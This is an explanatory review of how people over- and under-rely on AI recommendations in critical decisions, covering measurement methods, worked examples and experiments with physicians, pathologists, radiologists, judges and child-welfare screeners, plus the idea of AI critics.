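# Overreliance on AI recommendations in critical decisions, and whether AI critics can reduce it

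## What overreliance means and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting AI advice that is wrong. It can happen wherever an AI recommends and a person decides, for example when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis already on the screen, or a judge sets bail with a risk score in the file. The person is there partly to catch the system's mistakes but often misses them. One proposed remedy is a second AI that criticises the first one's answer before the person decides.

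A police case in Fargo, North Dakota, illustrates the problem. Detectives were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran photographs from fake IDs through facial recognition software and got a link to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who says she has never been to Fargo. They passed the link to the Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps spent more than five months in custody. Bank records showed she was over 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. She is suing for $10 million,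 according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

It is hard to establish in this case whether the software was wrong or how much the police relied on it. The software worked from the photo on a fake ID, which may not show the person who carried it, so Lipps may have been a reasonable match for the photo without being the person the detectives were looking for. The West Fargo police had the same match and charged nobody because they lacked evidence. The Fargo police also made their own comparison. According to the trade site PPC Land, a detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in face, build and hairstyle. But the detective already had the name from the match, and nobody can now say what the detective would have concluded without it. Every attempt to measure overreliance faces some version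 of this problem.

### The basic terms

The *advising AI* is the system whose recommendation a person must accept, change or reject. *Overreliance* means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting its advice when the advice is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

These terms all describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. *Automation bias* is a tendency to favour an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can explain overreliance, but a person who is short of time, or who lacks the knowledge to see the mistake, may accept wrong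 advice without being biased towards the machine.

There is no general reason to think overreliance is a worse error than underreliance, although it gets most of the attention. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag leads to unnecessary and possibly harmful care if the doctor is right, but overriding it may harm the patient if the tool is right. The doctor does not know which is right. A rule such as "be more sceptical" reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

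Rejecting an AI recommendation can be the right response. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) describes a case in Nevada where a hospital system reportedly raised a sepsis alert for an older patient with a dialysis catheter, and the alert triggered a protocol that included intravenous fluids. A nurse objected that the fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a physician ordered a different treatment.

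The vocabulary of overreliance predates modern AI and comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *disuse*, which is relying on it too little. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate these with the newer terms overreliance and underreliance. The term "automation bias" goes back to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied how pilots and other operators used automated aids in the 1990s.

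That research tradition also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines an *error of commission* as acting on a mistaken recommendation without checking it against other information, and an *error of omission* as failing to act because the aid gave no alert. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning makes an error of commission. The Fargo arrest was also an error of commission. A radiologist who passes over a tumour because the software left it unmarked makes an error of omission.

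Errors of omission are easy to overlook in laboratory experiments. When the AI answers every question, participants cannot miss a problem because the AI failed to flag it. In real use, a tool may mark some scans and leave others blank, and a blank scan is also a form of advice.

### Why agreement is not overreliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It has two defects.

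People often reach the same answer as an AI without relying on it. If a doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway and the AI also suggests pneumonia, their agreement is not evidence of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats cases of agreement as uninformative because the person may have relied on the advice or may already have held the same view.

The other defect is that agreement takes no account of whether the advice was right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same level of agreement can therefore lead to very different accuracy. If an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on seven, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones gets all ten right. If the three overrides all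 fall on correct recommendations, the person adopts all three wrong ones and gets only four right. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows 70% of each, should expect to get 58% right (70% of the 70% where the AI is right, plus 30% of the 30% where it is wrong).

The *switch fraction* is a better measure than agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of times people changed their answer to match the system's, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. For numerical estimates, the corresponding measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate as a fraction of the distance between that estimate and their own first one. Someone who first estimates 10, sees the AI's 20 and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of one half. Both measures detect influence,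 which agreement does not, but neither shows whether the influence improved the answer.

To know that, a researcher needs the correct answer and a record of what the person would have decided alone. Researchers usually get this record in one of two ways. In the two-step design, which comes from older work on human advisers, each participant commits to an answer, sees the advice, then answers again. In the other design, a separate group works through the same cases without AI. Researchers can use this group's *unaided accuracy*, meaning how often people are right without the AI, to tell whether advice helps on average, but not which individual decisions it changed.

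The two-step design, in which people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and can then revise their answer, has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may become anchored to their first answer and defend it, and that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent first judgment. A radiologist whose screen shows the AI's marks from the start may behave differently from a volunteer who has already committed to an answer. Results from the two-step design may therefore understate overreliance at work, though it is hard to say by how much.

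The same review gives other reasons for caution. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers. Thirteen studies reported overreliance as a separate measure and only eight reported underreliance that way, so overreliance looks like the larger problem partly because more studies measured it.

### Two rates and a worked example

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the pair of measures that much of the recent literature uses. Both apply only when the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right.

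- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong judgments that right advice corrects. Take all the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and count the fraction in which the person ended up right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right judgments that the person keeps against wrong advice. Take all the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and count the fraction in which the person stayed right.

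One minus the first rate is underreliance, and one minus the second is overreliance. A perfect score is 100% on both.

This example shows how the two rates combine. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and people alone get 700 right. Their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases people get wrong than on the others. Then both are right on 630 cases (90% of 700), only the AI is right on 270, only the person is right on 70, and both are wrong on 30. Suppose also that both rates are 64%, close to what a 2026 study of physicians found, and that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

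| Before the advice | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 |
| Only the AI right | 270 | 173 |
| Only the person right | 70 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 |

The assisted person is right on about 848 cases. That is much better than the 700 they would have got right alone, but worse than the 900 the AI would have got right without supervision. People who argue about AI advice tend to cite only one of these comparisons.

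Although the two rates are equal, underreliance causes about 97 errors here and overreliance only about 25, because an accurate AI gives more right advice than wrong. To beat the AI while still keeping 64% of their right judgments when the advice is wrong, the person would have to accept right advice in more than 225 of the 270 cases, or about 83%. If the AI were right less often than the person, overreliance would cause more errors than underreliance at these same rates.

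The overreliance rate in this example also depends on the definition. The person ends up sharing 55 of the AI's 100 wrong answers, 25 because of the advice and 30 that they would have got wrong anyway. A study that records only final answers would report overreliance of 55%. Schemmer and colleagues' measure gives 36%, because it covers only the 70 cases that the person first got right. Agreement alone does not show reliance either, since this person agrees with the AI on 660 of the 1,000 cases before seeing any advice. For reasons like these, figures from different studies are often not comparable, so it helps to check the denominator before interpreting them.

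Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half the participants saw only the verdict. The other half also saw the words that most influenced it highlighted in the review. With the verdict alone, people corrected 29.6% of their wrong judgments when the advice was right and kept 71.9% of their right judgments when the advice was wrong. With the highlighted words, they corrected 38.9% of their wrong judgments and kept about the same share of their right ones, 69.5%.

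The high second figure seems to reflect stubbornness more than the ability to recognize wrong advice that Schemmer and colleagues inferred from it. In the group without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers, and their accuracy was no better after advice (53.9%) than before it (55.5%). The rate of switching to correct advice therefore needs to be read together with the rate of rejecting wrong advice. When the two add up to about 100%, people are following good and bad advice equally often. In the worked example they add up to 128%, so that person has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

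The low willingness to switch was not obviously a mistake, either. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Experiments often oversample wrong advice because otherwise there would be too few errors to study. As a result, the raw accuracy figures do not apply to a workplace where the AI is wrong one time in ten.

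A more recent experiment shows why a single overall score is not enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice that draws on several kinds of data and found that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

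Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the field's notion of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. They instead separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell when it is right, and compare the result with the best anyone could do by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. The objection has merit, because a person can follow a sensible policy and still accept wrong advice when nothing in the case indicated the error. The two rates still count this as overreliance, so they are a poor guide to whether people should be blamed, even though they describe accurately what people did.

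### Language models are harder to measure

All of this assumes that the AI gives one answer, which is either right or wrong, and that the person either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit these assumptions poorly.

Language models give long answers that can be partly right. A user may accept only the general direction of an answer, or only some of its facts. A model may also give arguments for both options and recommend neither. When it does recommend one, a user may find an argument convincing but still decide against the recommendation, and it is unclear whether to count this as reliance.

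A partly wrong answer can do considerable damage. An English police force used AI to prepare intelligence material for a decision to ban an Israeli football club's supporters from a match in Birmingham. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Microsoft's Copilot invented one claim that helped to justify the ban. An "accept or reject" score for the material as a whole would be of little use here, because it would not show who checked that claim.

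Overreliance is harder to measure in a conversation. The model's first reply may shape the user's follow-up questions, and by the time the user decides, there is no independent first judgment to compare the decision with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and without one the terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" do not apply.

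Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several substitutes. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much came from the model, track changes from one conversation turn to the next, record whether people open the sources, or plant errors and see who finds them. Planted errors seem the most useful for critical decisions because researchers know the right answer in advance.

They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that overreliance would mean relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal. This is less convincing, because a patient can follow sound advice and still get worse, or follow bad advice and recover. Outcomes over many cases are informative, but a single bad outcome may be due to bad luck rather than bad judgment.

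The same paper contains one of the few attempts to count overreliance outside the laboratory. The researchers had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving all kinds of AI. All three models labelled 147 of the reports, or 11%, as overreliance. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of 100 reports by hand and agreed with the models on 78 of them. For the reports in the sample that the models had labelled as overreliance, the researcher agreed about 70% of the time. The researchers consider this level of agreement good enough for describing trends but too weak for stronger claims.

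Even if every incident were labeled correctly, the count would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted decisions went unreported. The database also misses most underreliance. When a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient deteriorates, the event may look like ordinary medical error, so nobody reports it as an AI incident. The count is evidence that overreliance happens in practice and does harm, but estimates of how common it is, and how it compares with underreliance, have to come from experiments.

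### Critics, interpreters and the question they raise

An *AI critic* is a second AI, or a second use of the same one, that looks for errors in the advising AI's output and reports them to a person. An *AI interpreter* restates or breaks down another AI's answer so that a person can judge it, without giving an answer of its own. For instance, it might split a long recommendation into separate claims. Either can be a *narrow AI*, a system built for one limited task such as finding bugs in code or checking citations. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases, an error that a citation checker could have caught.

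In terms of the two rates, a critic is meant to help people keep their right judgments when the advice is wrong. But it can also raise a *false alarm*, reporting an error that is not there, which can lead people to reject right advice. An accurate advising AI gives far more right advice than wrong, so a critic has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. In the example above, the advice causes only 25 mistaken answers, so it would not take many false alarms to cancel the critic's benefit.

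The question is whether people make better decisions with an AI critic than without one, counting both kinds of error, and whether changing how they consult the advising AI would improve their decisions more. Much of the disagreement is about whether a critic finds errors that the advising AI and the person both miss, and whether the person can check what the critic reports.

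## How often professionals follow wrong AI advice

Professionals who start with the right answer and then see wrong AI advice abandon it between one-seventh and two-thirds of the time, depending on the study and what comes with the advice. Most of the evidence is from medicine, where researchers can recruit experts and usually know the right answer. In several of these experiments, the same professionals made better decisions on average with the AI than without it, so the results are easy to quote selectively.

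### Physicians and cited evidence

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

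Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians changed their answer in 17 of them (35%). Overreliance therefore explains at most 17 of the 23 new errors. In the other six, the physician changed a right answer even though CORA had given the same one.

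Behaviour differed sharply according to whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The left-hand column is worrying because physicians who had read a passage and judged it supportive switched 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without settling the question, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians often missed this.

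The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the study does not establish that attaching a citation to a wrong answer lowers resistance from 92% to 35%. The physicians rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already wavering may have been readier to find support in the passage. The two percentages are also based on 25 and 23 decisions, respectively, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

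Physicians who saw no support mostly kept their own answers whether or not CORA was right, so the high resistance in the right-hand column is weak evidence of good judgment. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support, and they rejected its answer in 33 of those 50. Over the whole experiment, physicians rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times. Seeing support was a sensible reason to switch, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a physician saw support.

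Every physician saw citations, so the experiment cannot show how they would have treated the same answers without citations. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from the physicians taking a second look at the question.

### Planted errors and missing baselines

Training professionals in the weaknesses of AI might make them less likely to follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

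About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Participants given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it had been altered, the average gap on those cases was about twice as large.

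This result shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. It does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the trial had no group without AI. One group had access to good advice for all six cases and the other for only three, so part of the gap between them comes from the second group having less good advice. The trial also did not test the training itself, because every participant had taken it.

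In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the support system suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the system suggested a wrong one. Wrong advice may not explain the whole gap, because the cases that an AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too, and clinicians would have missed some of them unaided. The same problem affects any study that compares decisions made with right advice to decisions made with wrong advice.

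*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. The AI produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half, chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it, and in 38.8% where the doctor could not.

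Most of what looks like overreliance here would have happened without the AI. The remaining 17 points are the best estimate of the AI's effect, but with only 13 doctors, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Doctors using the AI included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the researchers barred the unassisted doctors from looking anything up. The company that makes the tool was also one of the institutions behind the study.

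### Physicians who had the evidence in front of them

In the experiments above, physicians could recognise wrong advice only by thinking harder about the case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied what happens when physicians see evidence against the AI patient by patient. In two experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

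The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. When asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

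The mistake persists partly because acting on the labels produces evidence that seems to confirm them. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and only 14 of the 30 "low" ones. The five-patient difference comes entirely from withholding the drug. To discover this, the physician would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and few people do that in their heads while making 60 decisions.

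This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the drug did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, whether the AI had labeled them "high" or "low". Physicians still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, when the right answer was zero for both. The AI's labels explain the 20-point gap between those ratings but not all of the overestimate, since people tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

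Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought the AI was reliable to follow it more closely, but found no such effect in the first experiment. This is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

The setting was very artificial. The physicians were self-described doctors on Prolific, an online survey platform. They knew nothing about any patient except the label, and they weren't told whether the AI had been validated. General practitioners are trained to apply classifications that others have tested, so with no other information it was reasonable to start by believing the label. Their mistake was changing that belief so little after seeing 60 outcomes. The study also had no group whose labels came from a human colleague, so the results may show deference to labels in general more than to AI.

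### What a 7% rate means

A much lower figure comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

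The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected an error, and 38 made a right estimate wrong. Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments, which is the reported automation bias rate. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found across other medical fields.

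That 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the expert was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. The chance that an expert with a right answer gives in to wrong advice must be higher. As a share of all decisions, overreliance in the dermatology experiment was 2.3% (17 of 736). So the pathologists lost right answers about three times as often per decision as the physicians, even though 7% looks much lower than the physicians' 35%. The main reason is probably that the pathologists' AI was wrong far more often.

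With the AI, the experts' mean error still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. Average error and decisions can change differently because an expert can move from 60% to a more accurate 50% without crossing the threshold for the test, while a small move from 27% to 23% may change the decision.

The experts gave up correct judgments as often under time pressure as without it, 19 times each. But when they did so under time pressure, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. The experiment also lacked a group that repeated the task without AI. An estimate made by eye can drift across a threshold in two weeks for no particular reason, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

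### Experts who resist

Some experts rarely change their answers after seeing AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions in 24 sets of images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. When the AI was right and the dermatologist wrong, the dermatologist switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

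As in the hotel-review experiment, the second figure is high mostly because the dermatologists were reluctant to switch at all. When advice could have changed the result, they switched slightly more often to wrong answers than to right ones, although a broader measure in the same study showed slightly more reliance on right advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. They missed 1,245 chances to correct an error and were misled by wrong advice 82 times.

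Even with this degree of resistance, misleading advice lowered dermatologists' performance from 51.0% to 43.9%, according to *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026). Its reliance rates are almost identical to those of Küper and colleagues, so the two studies may well use the same data and should not count as independent evidence. In the paper's art task, for people without expertise, performance fell further, from 51.2% to 34.0%. The participants in that task who best resisted misleading advice tended to score lower when the advice was right, as one would expect if many of them were simply stubborn.

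Intensive care doctors show a more encouraging kind of resistance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better than the treatment doctors had given. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated cases, where doctors say they most want help.

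The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complicated written cases, for which a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw the AI's single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time. That difference was not statistically significant, but the physicians who saw the recommendation still did much better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it.

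Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they could see the AI's recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they could not. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which is overreliance. But when the recommendation was poor, physicians also tended to pick a neighbouring option, such as the same medication with a little less fluid, and these adjusted plans were usually better. A measure that records only whether people accept or reject advice would count all these plans as rejections. Several physicians wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient, and one compared it to having someone looking over their shoulder.

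People may follow wrong AI advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust on average in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### Experience and biased advice: the 2023 experiments and after

The best-known experiment on the effect of experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

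The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience.

| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are among the largest in the literature. But they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how many grades the radiologists would have got right with no suggestion. A wrong BI-RADS grade also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can lead to similar care.

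The later pathology experiment and German dermatology study also found that experienced professionals rely less on AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of seniority even among breast imaging trainees, though it included only 20.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, junior residents 80% and senior residents 84%. But this AI was very accurate, and the diagnoses clinicians accepted from it were right 96% of the time. When professors rejected its advice, they ended up right in only 11 of 26 cases. Experience seems to make people harder to persuade in general, so they reject more good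 advice as well as more bad advice.

The other landmark study of 2023 tested AI with a systematic bias, meaning that it errs consistently in one direction for some kind of patient. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study with written cases that advice from biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that showing a visual explanation of what the model had focused on did not remove the effect. The hope had been that doctors would discount the advice if they could see that the model had focused on something irrelevant.

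*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether a language model's written reasoning helps physicians diagnose rare blood diseases. Physicians diagnosed a case on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their diagnoses mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not help. They tended to rate those answers as neutral or poor, so they had apparently noticed a problem. The result is in the same direction as the earlier one, but the estimates are extremely imprecise, and a physician whose diagnosis doesn't improve after bad advice has not necessarily relied on it.

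### Soldiers, judges and child-welfare screeners

Outside medicine there are fewer experiments with professionals, and the best evidence comes from records of real decisions. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The software was older and rule-based, but the crew made the same kind of error as a radiologist who accepts a wrong grade. Automation bias only partly explains the error, because the inquiry also thought that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and soldiers who believe a missile is coming have a strong reason not to wait.

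Professionals sometimes disregard advice instead of following it. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly and judges drifted back towards their old habits. Nobody knows how many of the judges' departures from the scores were mistakes, because there is no way to find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

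The clearest case of professionals resisting bad advice in real work comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there see a risk score calculated from county records when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault meant they were shown some wrong scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

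"Wrong" here means that the screen showed a different score from the one the model should have produced, whether or not that score matched the actual danger to the child. Still, the finding is hard to explain unless the screeners were judging the cases for themselves. They could probably do so because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had only a label and a run of outcomes, and the Patriot crew had only a minute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Access to independent information probably matters too.

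### Written cases and live decisions

Nearly all the medical studies use written cases, stored images or simulated patients. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on physicians and AI advice, acknowledges that a web-based tool cannot fully recreate the risk in a real decision or the conversations that doctors have about patients. Participants in an online study may be more careless than they would be at work, because following a wrong suggestion harms no one. They may equally be more careful, because they might have only 16 questions to answer and no patients waiting.

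Participants may also behave differently because they see wrong advice more often than they would in practice. Researchers planted errors in three of six cases in the ChatGPT trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Participants who notice several bad suggestions in half an hour may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate overreliance. When errors are rare, people have less reason to keep checking. However, an expert who uses the same tool for a year may learn where it tends to go wrong, and half-hour experiments can't measure that effect.

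Trials with real patients are scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. An algorithm did little better than guessing when it tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it reveals little about how often doctors follow wrong advice. The trial did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and a few bad decisions among many ordinary ones would not show up in such a test.

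Reviews also do not show how often professionals follow wrong AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or a related bias, but many of the others may not have looked for it.

The studies that followed people's answers before and after advice do allow a rough comparison of benefit and harm.

| Study | Decisions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
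|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Küper and colleagues | about 5,350 | 139 | 82 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 |

The counts are not strictly comparable. The first two rows include every change of answer. In the ear study, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer in 33 of the 46 diagnoses that went from right to wrong, so at most 13 were overreliance. The other two rows include only changes in response to advice that contradicted the person. The table still shows that AI advice can have a large net benefit even when some people over-rely on it, and that the benefit depends heavily on how good the AI is. Harm exceeds benefit only in the row for the AI that was badly wrong on many of its images.

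None of these comparisons includes the AI's accuracy on its own, but for the 46 physicians it can be calculated from the published counts. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and the physicians who had its help were right in 82.6%.

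## Whether deferring to an accurate system is a mistake

The physicians who consulted CORA would have done better if they had copied its answers. Someone who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI, so a person with AI advice can be less accurate than the AI only by overturning more right answers than wrong ones.

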